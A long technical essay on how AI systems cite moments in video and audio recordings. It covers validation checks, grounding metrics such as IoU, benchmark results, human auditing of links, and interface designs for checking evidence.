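ReVIEW parses the model's reply with Pydantic, a programming library that checks data against a declared format. This format requires the time to be a whole number, so it rejects "23:10" but accepts 999999. It also accepts a partial answer with an empty list of citations. A program can catch many more invalid citations by confirming three things before it displays the answer:

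1. The file exists, and the user selected it and has permission to open it.
2. The time falls within the length of the recording.
3. The time belongs to a passage that the model received.

Suppose the model reads "23:10" in a transcript and converts it to 2310 seconds instead of 1390. Checking the file and its length won't reveal the mistake, because 2310 seconds is 38:30, which exists in a 40-minute recording. But if the model received only the passages from 22:40 to 23:40 and from 36:20 to 37:10, checking whether the time falls within one of them will.

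But if the model received the whole transcript, as it does when a ReVIEW user selects one file, every moment in the recording falls within a passage it received. The program can then require the cited time to match the start of a transcript line, since the model was given no other times. A wrong time would pass only if it matched the start of another line.

OpenAI's guide uses a stricter method. Each stretch of the transcript has an ID, such as "seg_005", and the model has to cite the ID together with a quote from that stretch. A program flags the citation if the ID doesn't exist or the quote doesn't appear in that stretch, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalization. In one test, the program flags a citation that attributes "I will send the contract tomorrow" to a stretch in which the speaker promised a prototype.

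A quote can match the transcript without supporting the statement it is cited for. In the guide's demonstration, one speaker's inferred role is "OpenAI technical seller or solution owner". Both quotes cited for this role match the transcript, but neither mentions OpenAI. The guide's format also has no citations for the summary or the draft follow-up email, which many people would read first.

Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that guarantees valid pointers into the documents a developer supplies. The feature splits documents into sentences by default, but developers can supply their own units, which Anthropic recommends for transcripts. If each transcript line is a unit, the model cites a line number and the program looks up the time. The feature fits poorly with a prompt like ReVIEW's, because Anthropic warns that the model may give few or no citations when asked for only JSON.

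Models can also cite material they never received. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked models to cite a time in the video and label the evidence as visual or audio. Some of the models could not process sound, yet up to 31.6% of their citations were to audio. A program can reject such citations if it keeps a record of what it sent the model.

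Removing the button when a citation fails a check is not enough, because the statement stays on the screen and looks like any other. The program could prompt the model again, or display a message that it found no source. OpenAI's code keeps the statement but marks the output for human review. ReVIEW displays its answers while the model is still writing them, so it would need to check each citation as it arrives.

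### One link per sentence or per claim

The second sentence in the roof example makes two claims, that the committee postponed its decision and that the second roofer has since visited. It has a link for each, but the member can't tell which link supports which claim. Someone who opens only the May recording could conclude that the whole sentence is correct, even if the June visit never happened.

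Linking each claim separately solves this, but the software first has to find the claims. To score citations, Wan and colleagues had models split each sentence into its smallest checkable facts and replace pronouns with names, such as "it" with "the committee", so that each fact would make sense alone. Each fact was supposed to keep all the citations from its original sentence, but the best method did this only 86.4% of the time.

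Separate links also clutter the page. An answer with ten sentences and three claims in each would need at least 30 links. Asking the model for short sentences with one claim each is simpler and gives much of the same benefit. ReVIEW's format allows this, since a partial answer can be as short as a developer likes. If some sentences have to stay long, figures, names and decisions could have their own links, because mistakes in them are often serious and a short clip is usually enough to check them.

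### Citing while writing or afterwards

ReVIEW's model writes the citations along with the answer. A system can also write the answer first and then look for a passage to support each sentence. Wan and colleagues compared these approaches on 100 questions from each of two collections. Questions in the first were mainly about recognizing what happens in a video, while those in the second required more reasoning. The researchers' software scored each set of citations by multiplying the share of checkable sentences that had a citation by a measure of how well the citations supported the facts. These are the scores, out of 100, for the five models that could process both sound and pictures:

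| Model | Recognition, cited while writing | Recognition, cited afterwards | Reasoning, cited while writing | Reasoning, cited afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 64.4 | 69.2 | 56.9 | 44.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 51.7 | 65.2 | 41.8 | 36.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 54.1 | 60.8 | 41.5 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Instruct | 29.0 | 45.4 | 9.8 | 17.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni-Thinking | 31.3 | 56.3 | 4.8 | 12.8 |

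Adding citations after writing the answer worked better than citing while writing for all five models on recognition questions. On reasoning questions, it worked better for the Qwen models but worse for the Gemini models. The Qwen models had scored very low when citing while writing, because they left nearly two-thirds of the checkable sentences without a citation and Qwen3-Omni-Thinking often wrote times in an invalid format.

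The researchers noticed that models adding citations after writing an answer tended to attach steps of reasoning to random moments in the video. If nobody in a meeting said "so the roof will probably not be finished by winter", a sentence stating that conclusion has no matching moment in the recording. A system that adds links afterwards therefore needs to be able to leave such a sentence unlinked, or to link the facts that support the conclusion.

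Asking for citations had little consistent effect on whether the Gemini models answered correctly. Accuracy changed by −1.4 to +4.2 percentage points, which is not much with 100 questions per collection. Making Gemini 3 Flash work through recognition questions as a series of programmed steps raised its citation scores by 9.6 points on average but lowered its accuracy by 7.4. Among these methods, having the model search for evidence scored slightly better than having it write the times directly (76.4 against 74.3 in one comparison).

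The passage a model cites may also not contain enough information to produce its answer. Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026), in *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, had models answer questions about documents and list the sentences that supported each answer. They then repeated each question, giving the model only those sentences. The answer stayed the same in about 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash, all of which are now old models.

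The BLIP system looks for evidence after the model has answered. It finds a small set of sentences that leads the model to the same answer, then removes sentences until dropping any remaining one would change the answer. This takes about as much computation as asking the original question. The reader gets the resulting short passage as evidence, which would be valuable for a long transcript too.

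The short passage that BLIP keeps is enough to produce the model's answer, but that answer may be wrong. In the roof meeting, the committee's warm response at 23:10 alone could lead a model to answer "approved, $15,000." BLIP would then discard the postponement at 36:40 because the answer stays the same without it. A short passage is easier to check, but a designer who uses this method should also search for passages that contradict the answer.

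### Speech, pictures or both

ReVIEW originally used only speech. Version 1.2.0, from May 2025, can optionally extract the words shown on screen too, according to release notes from AWS (2025). It uses these words only for questions about a single video, because it does not add them to the index it searches for questions about several. A figure on a slide can therefore help answer a question about one meeting, but not a question about every meeting this year.

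Speech alone is simpler to process and is often enough for a meeting where people mostly talk, but it doesn't show what someone means when they point to a whiteboard and say "let's go with this one." Kumar's system captions video frames, but only one every five seconds, so it can miss a slide that appears for three. Indexing the video directly may not cover speech well either. AWS warns that one of its models for this purpose has limited support for searching speech, and directs developers who need speech search to a tool that processes the recording first.

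If a system uses both video and audio, its links should show whether to look or listen. A reader who opens a link expecting to hear a figure might reject a correct answer because the figure appeared only on a slide. *EvaOmni* (2026), a test of how well models understand video with sound, requires visual and audio evidence in separate lists, with a start and end time for each item. An interface could use these lists to add labels such as "on screen" and "spoken" to its links.

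### "Hyperpaths" and the limits of the transcript

AWS's post demonstrates ReVIEW with an answer that contains a mistake. A user has uploaded talks from re:Invent, an AWS conference, and asks what is new with SageMaker, AWS's machine learning service. ReVIEW answers that AWS has announced "Hyperpaths". The user presses the button beside the answer, which starts the video at the cited moment, and sees that the product is called SageMaker HyperPod.

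The mistake came from the transcript. AWS calls it a hallucination, which is correct if the source is the recording, but the language model's output accurately reflected the transcript. The link was valid and led to the right moment. None of the program checks described above would have caught the error, because the file and time were real and a quote containing "Hyperpaths" would have matched the transcript. If the model's quote had used the correct name, "HyperPod", OpenAI's check would have flagged it.

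Showing a transcript excerpt beside the answer would not have helped either. The reader would have seen "Hyperpaths" in both and might have taken the excerpt as confirmation. Software that labels speakers creates a similar problem, since an excerpt that credits a promise to the wrong person looks just as convincing as a correct one.

| Error | Program checks | Transcript excerpt | Recording at the linked moment |
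|---|---|---|---|
| The link gives a file or time that doesn't exist | Reveal it | Nothing to read | Nothing to play |
| The link leads to a real but irrelevant moment | Sometimes reveal it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| The answer misreports the transcript | Miss it | Reveals it | Reveals it |
| The transcript has a wrong word | Miss it | Repeats it | Reveals it if the sound or picture is clear |
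| The transcript names the wrong speaker | Miss it | Repeats it | Reveals it if the listener can tell who is speaking |
| Someone reverses the decision later | Miss it | Misses it | Misses it |

Researchers who check answers against transcripts alone can be misled by transcription errors. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello, 2026), AI models judged 11,943 claims that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had made with citations to YouTube videos. The judging models received each video's title, description and automatic transcript, but not its sound or pictures. If a transcript got a name wrong, they could mark a claim that repeated the mistake as supported and one with the correct name as unsupported.

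The recording doesn't always show whether an answer is right. In AWS's account the user *sees* the correct name, so it may have been on a slide. Someone who had just read "Hyperpaths" and only had the sound might well hear "Hyperpaths". Extracting the on-screen text could have given the model the right spelling, though only for a question about that one video. The different example now on AWS's page for the code doesn't show that ReVIEW handles such transcription errors better than before. Its answer has the correct name, but the user's question, "What are Hyperpods", already contained nearly the right name.

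The post first says that people can find information in long recordings "without the risk of AI hallucinations," but in the example ReVIEW did produce a hallucination. A later reference to "mitigating" the risk is more accurate, because the link makes mistakes easier to find but no less likely.

Even the weaker claim depends on people pressing the button. "Hyperpaths" is a believable product name, so someone who didn't know SageMaker would have little reason to doubt it. The post reports no user study, so there is no evidence in it of how often people open the links, how many errors they catch or how much time they save. AWS describes the application as a "proof-of-value" that is not ready for production use.

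## Testing whether the cited moment supports the statement

A test of a timestamped citation has to check separately whether the cited time exists, whether that moment concerns the topic, and whether it supports the statement. Program checks like those in the previous section can determine whether the time exists, but not what the people in the recording meant.

Suppose the statement is that the committee approved a $15,000 quote for the roof. A link to 12:10, where somebody reads out last year's price, is about the roof but doesn't support the statement. A link to 23:10 may support the figure but not the approval. Someone who checked only whether each clip was about the roof would accept both links.

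Most published research concerns temporal grounding, or finding the start and end of the moment that matches a question or statement. In a typical benchmark, people mark the right moment in each video, and researchers measure how closely a system's interval matches it.

### Overlap and waiting time

The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two intervals divided by their combined span. Suppose a system cites 2:00–2:20 and the evidence runs from 2:10 to 2:40. The overlap is 10 seconds and the combined span is 40, so the IoU is 0.25. Many benchmarks require at least 0.5, so this citation would count as wrong, even though a viewer who starts at 2:00 reaches the evidence in ten seconds.

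If the system cites 2:20–2:50 instead, the overlap is 20 seconds and the combined span is still 40. IoU doubles to 0.5 and the citation passes, but the player starts ten seconds after the evidence begins. If the treasurer gives the figure at 2:12, the viewer won't hear it and may reject a correct answer.

IoU is also zero whenever the intervals don't overlap, as Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) point out in *TimeLens2*. A citation that ends one second before the evidence therefore scores the same as one that is half an hour away. To distinguish near misses from distant ones, they trained their model partly on the distance between the two intervals.

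The score also depends heavily on interval length. In *Accuracy Is Not Evidence*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took the intervals that a model called TimeLens-8B had predicted for a set of short videos and made each one eight seconds long, keeping its midpoint. The share with an IoU of at least 0.5 rose from 41.7% to 67.8%, although the model had not located any event more accurately. The share rose because eight seconds was closer to the length that the people who marked the videos tended to choose.

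In *Long-to-Short Video Evidence Reasoning for Grounded Question Answering*, Chen, Xiao and Yang (2026) prefer intersection over prediction (IoP), the share of the cited interval that lies inside the evidence. They argue that a few frames are often enough to answer a question, so a system needn't match the whole event. IoP is closer to what a viewer needs, but it also gives the late citation in the example the higher score, 20/30 against 10/20.

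A more useful measure for an interface is seconds to evidence, the time from where the player opens until the evidence begins. It is 10 seconds for the citation that starts at 2:00. Late starts need their own category, because counting a start that is 10 seconds late as minus 10 would cancel out a 10-second wait in the average. This measure also works for systems like ReVIEW, whose citations have no end time and therefore no IoU. End times matter if the player stops automatically, since a clip from 2:00 to 2:20 would cut off two-thirds of the evidence.

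### Where playback should start

The player should open slightly before the time that the system cites. If it opens too early, the viewer loses a few seconds, but if it opens too late, the viewer has to realize that something is missing, rewind and search, which can take much longer.

How much earlier a link should open depends on how late the links tend to be. Suppose a designer checks 100 links and finds that 70 open exactly where the evidence begins, 15 open 3 seconds late, 10 open 8 seconds late and 5 open 30 seconds late, and that the viewer loses a minute whenever a link opens late.

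| Player opens earlier by | Average wait | Links that still open late | Average loss from late starts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 0 s | 30% | 18 s | 18 s |
| 3 seconds | 2.1 s | 15% | 9 s | 11.1 s |
| 8 seconds | 6.4 s | 5% | 3 s | 9.4 s |
| 30 seconds | 27.3 s | 0% | 0 s | 27.3 s |

Eight seconds is the best of these. Going from 3 seconds to 8 makes another 10% of the links open in time, which saves 0.10 × 60 = 6 seconds on average. It also makes viewers of the 85% that were already in time wait 5 seconds longer, which adds 4.25 seconds on average. Going from 8 to 30 saves only 3 seconds and adds about 21. An extra second is worth adding as long as the share of links it makes open in time, multiplied by the seconds lost to a late start, exceeds the share that already open in time.

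If a late start adds only 40 seconds, 3 seconds of lead-in becomes slightly better than 8, but a longer lead-in makes sense if late starts often lead people to reject right answers. Speech may also need a lead-in to be understood, since "yes, agreed" proves little without the motion before it. Starting playback at the beginning of the sentence or the speaker's turn would often provide that context.

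### Finding a topic in a meeting

The closest benchmark to the residents' association's problem comes from *Topic-to-Timestamp Alignment by Constrained Evidence Selection* (Yılbırt, Litvak and Färber, 2026) and uses 200 public recordings of municipal meetings. Systems were given 420 topics from these meetings and scored on how far each time they returned was from the start of the discussion.

The researchers' baseline system searched 30-second stretches of transcript and had a language model write a time. Their own system searched 90-second stretches by both meaning and exact words, and had the model give only the ID of the best stretch. A program then looked up that stretch's start time. With GPT-5.4, the share of cited times within 30 seconds of the correct time rose from 29.3% to 34.3%, and the average error fell from 1,118 seconds to 743, which is still more than 12 minutes.

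The search was the main difficulty. The right stretch was among the top five results for only half of the topics, up from 31.9% with the baseline, and a model can't choose a stretch it never receives. To isolate the effect of choosing an ID, the researchers tested a smaller model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, with the improved search and changed only the form of its reply. The average error was 1,049 seconds when the model wrote times and 761 seconds when it chose IDs.

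But the average error can improve while the typical link gets worse. Between the baseline and the full new system, Mistral's average error fell from 837 seconds to 761, while its median error rose from 150 to 204. The new system made fewer very large errors. The two medians cover slightly different sets of topics, because the new system also returned a usable time for 46 more, which may have been hard ones.

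Longer stretches could also have contributed, because the system returns the time when the stretch begins. If a discussion starts 40 seconds into the right stretch, the answer misses the 30-second limit, although a viewer who keeps watching will reach it. A designer could reduce this wait by having the model pick a line within the chosen stretch.

This benchmark tests whether a link reaches the right topic, not whether the discussion there supports a particular statement. One person marked the starting times, and the exact second is partly a matter of judgment because many topics emerge over several turns of conversation.

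### Visual evidence and strict matching

Spoken words are easier to locate in a recording than topics. *Listen First, Then Answer* (2026) uses speech recognition software that estimates a start and end time for each word, so a program that finds a quotation in the transcript can look up when it was said. The quotation may not match the transcript exactly. *TimeStampEval* (2025) deals with quotations from the lightly edited official record of the US Congress, which a program has to find in an automatic transcript of the same speeches.

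Visual events have no words to search for, and their boundaries are less clear. Someone who marks when a cook "adds the onions" has to decide whether the event starts when the hand reaches for the bowl or when the onions land in the pan. Many models also see only a sample of the frames. A model given 64 evenly spaced frames sees one about every three seconds in a three-minute video, but one every 37.5 seconds in a 40-minute meeting.

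*EG-VQA* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of visual evidence with 2,067 videos and 11,838 questions. The videos show everyday activities, cooking and practical instructions, and average about three minutes. A model has to answer each question in its own words and list the supporting evidence, with a time interval and a short description for each piece. The average question has 2.27 pieces of evidence, and the average piece lasts 34.4 seconds.

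The benchmark's evidence score, EG-F1, pairs the model's pieces of evidence with the reference pieces. Two pieces can match only if their intervals overlap enough and their descriptions are similar enough in meaning, as judged by comparing embeddings. Each piece can match only once. Precision is the share of the model's pieces that match, recall is the share of the reference pieces that match, and F1 combines them:

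F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a model lists three pieces, the reference lists two, and one pair matches, precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, or 40 on the benchmark's scale. The headline EG-F1 score averages the results at three levels of strictness.

The joint score multiplies each question's answer score by a softer version of EG-F1, then averages the results over all questions. The answer score is 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for a partly correct one and 0 for a wrong one. The softer EG-F1 gives partial credit by multiplying IoU by the similarity of the descriptions. A correct answer whose single piece of evidence has an IoU of 0.5 and a similarity of 0.8 therefore earns 0.4.

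The table compares GPT-5.6 Luna, the OpenAI model with the highest answer accuracy in the test, with three people who answered 200 of the questions.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Luna | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Strict answer accuracy | 32.1% | 56.7% |
| EG-F1, average | 10.6 | 56.3 |
| Joint score | 6.8 | 33.8 |
| F1 on time alone, IoU at least 0.1 | 57.1 | 93.3 |
| F1 on time alone, IoU at least 0.5 | 22.4 | 68.8 |
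| F1 on time alone, IoU at least 0.7 | 9.8 | 43.5 |
| EG-F1, IoU at least 0.3, similarity at least 0.5 | 25.6 | 84.6 |
| EG-F1, IoU at least 0.3, similarity at least 0.75 | 4.1 | 47.7 |

Luna's answer accuracy is more than half the human figure, but its evidence score is less than a fifth of the human score. The evidence gap is real, since it appears at every level of strictness. But 10.6 doesn't mean that only one in ten of Luna's citations would help a viewer, and 6.8 isn't the percentage of answers that were right for the right reasons.

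Strict matching lowers everyone's scores, partly because of timing errors, and the table helps to separate the causes. If a cited interval has the same length as the evidence but starts *x* seconds too early or too late, IoU is (length − *x*) / (length + *x*). For a 34.4-second event, IoU stays above 0.5 with an error of less than about 11 seconds, and above 0.7 with an error of less than about 6. For a figure that takes five seconds to say, an error of 1.7 seconds lowers IoU to 0.5.

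Wording affects the scores at least as much as timing does. Raising the required similarity to the reference description from 0.5 to 0.75, with the time requirement unchanged, cuts Luna's score from 25.6 to 4.1 and the human score from 84.6 to 47.7. People who found the right moment often described it differently from the reference. Those differences don't matter to a viewer who opens a link, so the scores on time alone are a better guide to whether links would be useful.

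The reference evidence also contains errors. GPT-4o wrote the questions from timed descriptions of the videos, two other models screened them, and people settled cases where those two models disagreed. When people audited 1,000 of the questions, they removed 44 and corrected 24. If the questions outside the audit are similar, roughly 4% of them are invalid.

### Right answers with the wrong evidence

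*Evidence-Backed Video Question Answering* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also found that models answer questions better than they locate the evidence. On 2,706 multiple-choice questions about videos of up to 200 seconds, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 83.7% correctly, but its intervals had an average IoU of 42.8% and an average IoP of 57.1%. OpenAI's o3 answered almost as many correctly (82.6%), but its average IoU was much lower, at 30.6%.

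Larger models weren't necessarily better at citing the right moment. The largest version of Qwen2.5-VL is 24 times the size of the smallest, and its answer accuracy was higher (76.2% versus 72.4%), but its IoU was slightly lower (20.5% versus 21.8%). Qwen3-VL-4B, a newer, small model, reached an IoU of 33.0%. The researchers think this is because its input places a time beside each video frame.

They also tested whether the evidence people had marked was needed. Blurring the marked objects beyond recognition in 200 samples reduced Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy from 81.3% to 61.1%, while blurring other regions reduced it only to 76.4%. The marked objects mattered, but the model still answered about three in five questions correctly without being able to recognize them, so a correct answer to a multiple-choice question is weak evidence that a model saw what it needed.

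Average scores don't show how often a correct answer comes with a wrong citation. Chen and colleagues report this for Time-R1, a small open model, on videos averaging about 40 seconds. For questions with the shortest evidence, the model answered 77.2% correctly, but only 15.9% of its replies were correct and also cited an interval at least half inside the evidence. About four in five of its correct answers therefore had a poor citation. For questions with the longest evidence, the figures were 82.4% and 67.1%. Errors often matter most when the evidence is short, such as a spoken figure or a brief show of hands, and a test that mixes such evidence with long discussions will overstate how well a system handles it.

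Newer models still have trouble with times. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OmniCompass*, tested 50 models on 820 videos averaging about six minutes, and ran a separate set of tasks that required sound on 240 of those videos. These are some of the results when the queries were in words alone:

| Model | Input | Questions answered correctly | Average IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Pictures | 73.3% | 32.6% |
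| GPT-6-Astra | Pictures | 69.4% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Pictures | 65.5% | 24.7% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | Pictures and sound | 80.3% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash | Pictures and sound | 75.9% | 29.2% |

The two percentages measure different things. The questions had five options, so guessing would get 20% right, and the events the models located were not the evidence for those questions. The models also worked from 49 or 64 frames per video. In the tasks with sound, the average event lasted about 7 seconds and frames were roughly 7 seconds apart, so a model might see an event in just one frame.

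The inputs a system gives the model matter a great deal. Each query had a second version with a reference image, and Liu and colleagues computed a consistency score that is high only if a model gives the right interval for both versions. Labeling each frame with its time raised this score by 18.3 points for Gemini-3.8-Flash on the tasks without sound. On the tasks that needed sound, adding the audio raised it by 29.4 points for Gemini-3.8-Flash and 11.1 for Qwen3.8-Omni-Flash, but lowered it by 1.5 for MiMo-V2.5, an open model.

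Long videos are harder still. In the results Zhu and colleagues collected, GPT-5 had an average IoU of 56.8% on a benchmark of clips lasting a few minutes and 20.0% on a benchmark of long videos. TimeLens2-8B, a much smaller model they trained to locate evidence, reached 70.2% and 47.7%.

### Whether the time depends on the video

A model can give the right interval without finding the event. If most events in a benchmark happen near the beginning, guessing "the first ten seconds" will often succeed. Jin and colleagues found that this fixed guess was two-thirds as accurate as Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one widely used benchmark. When they replaced every frame with a black one, the model still gave an interval for 12% of the questions. After they trained it on 2,400 examples with correct times, it gave an interval for 78% of the questions with black frames.

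They then measured how much a correct answer depends on the frames that show the event. In one video, somebody fixes a doorknob between 13.2 and 23.7 seconds. The researchers computed the probability the model assigned to the correct interval with the whole video, with the repair frames blacked out, and, as a placebo, with the same number of frames blacked out elsewhere. If the model relies on the event, the probability should fall much more when the repair frames are missing than when other frames are.

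Six models trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B to improve accuracy gained 9 to 20 percentage points, but none of them increased its dependence on the event by more than the researchers would expect from chance differences between training runs. A higher benchmark score therefore didn't show that a model had come to rely more on the evidence. The original model already used the video, since it got far fewer intervals right with the event blacked out than with the placebo. When the researchers rewarded reliance on the evidence directly, it increased in all five models they tried, though accuracy fell in one.

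Designers who use a commercial model usually can't see these probabilities, but they can run a cruder version of the test. They can remove the minute around 23:10 from the recording and its transcript, then ask about the roof quote again. As a placebo, they can repeat the question with a different minute removed instead, because answers sometimes change for no good reason. If the assistant still gives $15,000 without the relevant minute, it either found the figure elsewhere in the meeting or guessed.

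### Recognizing an event without being able to date it

Some models can recognize an event but can't reliably locate it in a video. In *Your VLM Already Knows When*, Huang, Devereux and Wang (2026) asked InternVL2-8B for the times of events in videos of about 30 seconds. Only 3.8% of its intervals had an IoU of at least 0.5 with the correct interval. When they showed it the correct clip and another clip of equal length from the same video, it gave the correct one a higher probability of showing the event 80.5% of the time.

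The researchers used this ability to find the times. They asked the model "Does this clip show…?" at 12 points spread across the video, took the three most promising, and asked again at eight more points around each. A program then put an eight-second window around the best one. With the same model, 53.4% of intervals now passed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's pass rate rose from 28.4% to 56.8%.

The researchers set the window length to the average event length in the benchmark's training data, which gave the method some help. The method also requires many questions. A half-minute video needs 36, and the first pass over a 40-minute meeting would need nearly 600 at the spacing the researchers used for cooking videos of several minutes. Only 13% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's intervals passed on those cooking videos. These are older, small models, and the OmniCompass results suggest that labeling frames with their times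 already fixes part of the problem in newer ones.

The study also suggests that asking a model how sure it is won't reliably filter out bad links. Three models designed to locate events expressed high confidence in 77% to 80% of the wrong times they gave. The probabilities from the yes-or-no questions were good for ranking clips within a video but not for comparisons across videos. The best clip scored below 0.17 in a tenth of the videos and above 0.9 in another tenth, so no single cutoff suited them all.

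### Auditing a system's citations

Benchmark scores can help in choosing a model, but they don't measure how many links in a particular product lead to a moment that supports the statement. To estimate that, people have to play a sample of the links.

The sample should consist of individual statements with their links, because one answer may contain both good and bad citations. It should come from real questions and recordings, and include extra statements that contain figures, names or decisions. It should take only a few statements from each recording, since one bad transcript can spoil many links. Statements without links need a separate count. If 10% of 200 sampled links are bad, the true rate is probably between about 7% and 15%, which is precise enough to find a serious problem but not to compare two similar systems.

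Two people should label every link independently. They play the recording from where the link opens, without seeing the transcript, the system's confidence or each other's labels. If the statement contains a name or a figure, they should write down what they hear *before* reading the statement, so that its wording doesn't influence them. They then record:

- whether the moment concerns the topic
- whether it supports the whole statement, part of it or none of it, or contradicts it
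- when the evidence begins and ends, and whether the player opened too late

The times show how many seconds pass before the evidence appears and help in choosing a lead-in. For a smaller sample, someone also has to check the whole recording for later reversals.

High agreement between the labelers can be misleading when most links are good. Suppose they agree on 160 good links and 20 bad ones, and disagree on another 20, with each labeler calling 10 of those good. They agree 90% of the time, but since each calls 85% of the links good, they would agree 74.5% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.61, which suggests that the instructions need work. A third person can settle the disagreements. Agreement doesn't guarantee that a label is right, because two people can mishear the same word. Zhu and colleagues faced a similar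 problem when they used two models to label training data. They kept an interval only if the two models produced nearly the same one, and then separately checked that it matched the description.

The labels can also set a threshold for hiding weak links. The system needs a score for each link, which could come from a second model that reads or watches the cited passage and judges whether it supports the statement. In the *EG-VQA* project, an AI judge agreed with a person on 193 of 200 answers, but it had a reference answer to compare them with. A model that checks links has no such help, so its scores need testing against the human labels. Suppose that 170 of the 200 links are good and 30 are bad, and that the scores separate them like this:

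| Hide links that score below | Bad links hidden | Good links hidden | Bad links among those still shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 0 | 0 | 30 of 200 (15%) |
| 0.3 | 12 | 4 | 18 of 184 (10%) |
| 0.5 | 20 | 14 | 10 of 166 (6%) |
| 0.8 | 26 | 60 | 4 of 114 (4%) |

Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 hides eight more bad links and ten more good ones. That is worthwhile if showing a bad link does at least 1.25 times as much harm as hiding a good one. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.8 hides six more bad links and 46 more good ones, which is worthwhile only if showing a bad link does nearly eight times as much harm. A bad link for the dose in a medical note might be that harmful, but one for the date of the next committee meeting probably isn't. The system should tell the reader when it has hidden a link, as it should for links that fail a program check.

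A threshold usually looks better on the links used to choose it than on new ones. The designer should therefore choose it on half of the sample and report results for the other half, separately for each kind of recording if there are enough links. A new model, speech recognizer or prompt can change the scores, so after any such change the designer should choose and test the threshold again on a fresh sample.

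## Choosing how the evidence opens: link, hover, excerpt or automatic playback

Even when a citation leads to the right moment, the reader still has some work to do, and how much depends on how the evidence opens. The residents' association could link its answer about the roof to the whole recording or to 23:10, or show the transcript beside the answer. It could also play a clip when the member clicks the citation, when the pointer passes over it, or as soon as the answer appears.

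| Design | What the member still has to do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Link to the whole file | Open it, find the passage, listen, compare | The search takes minutes |
| Link to a time | Click, listen in a separate player, compare, return to the answer | Few people click |
| Transcript excerpt beside the answer | Read, compare | It repeats the transcript's errors |
| Clip that plays on click | Click, listen, compare | Few people click |
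| Clip that plays on hover | Hold the pointer still, listen, compare | It can start by accident, and touchscreens have no pointer |
| Clip that plays when the answer appears | Listen and compare, or stop it | It interrupts people who didn't want it |

### A link to the whole file

Some AI search systems cite an entire video. When Samieyan Sahneh and Aiello audited Gemini's citations to YouTube, they found that the cited video did not support between 3.7% and 18.7% of claims, depending on the subject and which AI model judged them. They point out that a reader can search a web page for a phrase in seconds but has to scrub through a video. They argue that almost nobody will scrub through a video to check a claim, which is plausible, though they didn't measure it.

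The most common faults are also the hardest to check by playing a single clip. According to two of the three judging models, most of the unsupported claims contained a specific detail, such as an exact date or a name, that did not appear in the video's transcript, title or description. A reader has to go through the whole video to establish that a detail is missing. With a link to a time, the reader can play one clip and learn that the citation fails, but the detail might still come up elsewhere in the video.

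Documents have the same problem. In *VizCopilot*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a workplace chatbot with 14 people, who could see and open the files it had used. The display helped people notice when the chatbot was using the wrong material, but the researchers still list support for verification among its limitations.

### How long a check takes

The time to check one citation is

time = opening time + (seconds to evidence + evidence length) / playback speed

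Opening time is measured from when the user decides to check an answer until the recording starts playing near the right place. If the link opens the whole file, opening time includes the time the user spends searching for that place. Seconds to evidence, as before, is the wait until the evidence begins.

Suppose an answer about the meeting has six citations. For each one, playback starts 6 seconds before the evidence, which lasts 6 seconds. Finding the passage in the whole file takes 228 seconds, opening a timed link takes 3 seconds, and an automatic clip opens instantly.

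| Design | One check | Six checks | Six checks at 1.5 times normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to the whole file | 240 s | 24 min | 23 min 36 s |
| Link to a time | 15 s | 90 s | 66 s |
| Automatic playback | 12 s | 72 s | 48 s |

Replacing file links with timed links saves the member more than 22 minutes. Automatic playback saves another 18 seconds, less than the 24 seconds the member would save by playing the linked clips at 1.5 times normal speed. With only file links, the member would do better to play the whole 40-minute meeting at double speed, which takes 20 minutes and includes the postponement at 36:40.

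Automatic playback can also waste time. The six clips take 72 seconds even if the member wants only some of them. Links take 15 seconds each, so they are quicker for a member who wants to check four citations or fewer. If the member can skip an unwanted clip in 2 seconds, automatic playback is quicker for checking three or more.

The formula leaves out the time readers spend comparing the clip with the answer and then finding their place again. Putting the player inside the answer should help them find their place faster. Dovetail's *Read and verify answers* describes a customer research product that places clips in the chat reply, in a scrollable row if there are several.

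Reading an excerpt is faster than any of the designs in the table. A 30-word excerpt takes 12 seconds to hear at 150 words a minute and 7.5 seconds to read at 240. Six of these excerpts would take 45 seconds to read, with nothing to open.

### Phrase links on hover

The best evidence that easier access to a source helps people catch errors comes from written medical notes. In *Traceable Text*, Kambhamettu, Flores and Head (2024) placed an AI-generated summary beside the note it summarized and linked phrases in the summary to passages in the note. Linked phrases had a light blue background, and hovering over one turned it and the matching passage a deeper blue. For example, hovering over "apart from an abnormal heart sound" highlighted the doctor's shorthand for a heart murmur.

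GPT-4 wrote each summary, split it into claims and matched the claims to passages. Specialists in medical information checked 159 links across 10 notes and judged 129 completely correct. Another 18 had slight differences in meaning, such as a link from "sore throat and cough" to a diagnosis that doesn't always involve both, and 12 were wrong. Many of the wrong links came from hallucinations in the summary, so a mismatched link was sometimes a useful sign that the summary itself was wrong.

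The researchers recruited 21 people with a median age of 60, most of them from a patient and family advisory council. They excluded one person, who did not finish, from the numerical results. The other 20 each answered four questions about summaries that contained real GPT-4 hallucinations, then four about summaries that doctors had verified. Participants had links for half of the questions in each set. Every question had five options, any number of which could be correct, so a guess had about a 3% chance of being right.

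| | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, summaries with hallucinations | 12.5% | 70% |
| Average time, summaries with hallucinations | 2.9 min | 1.8 min |
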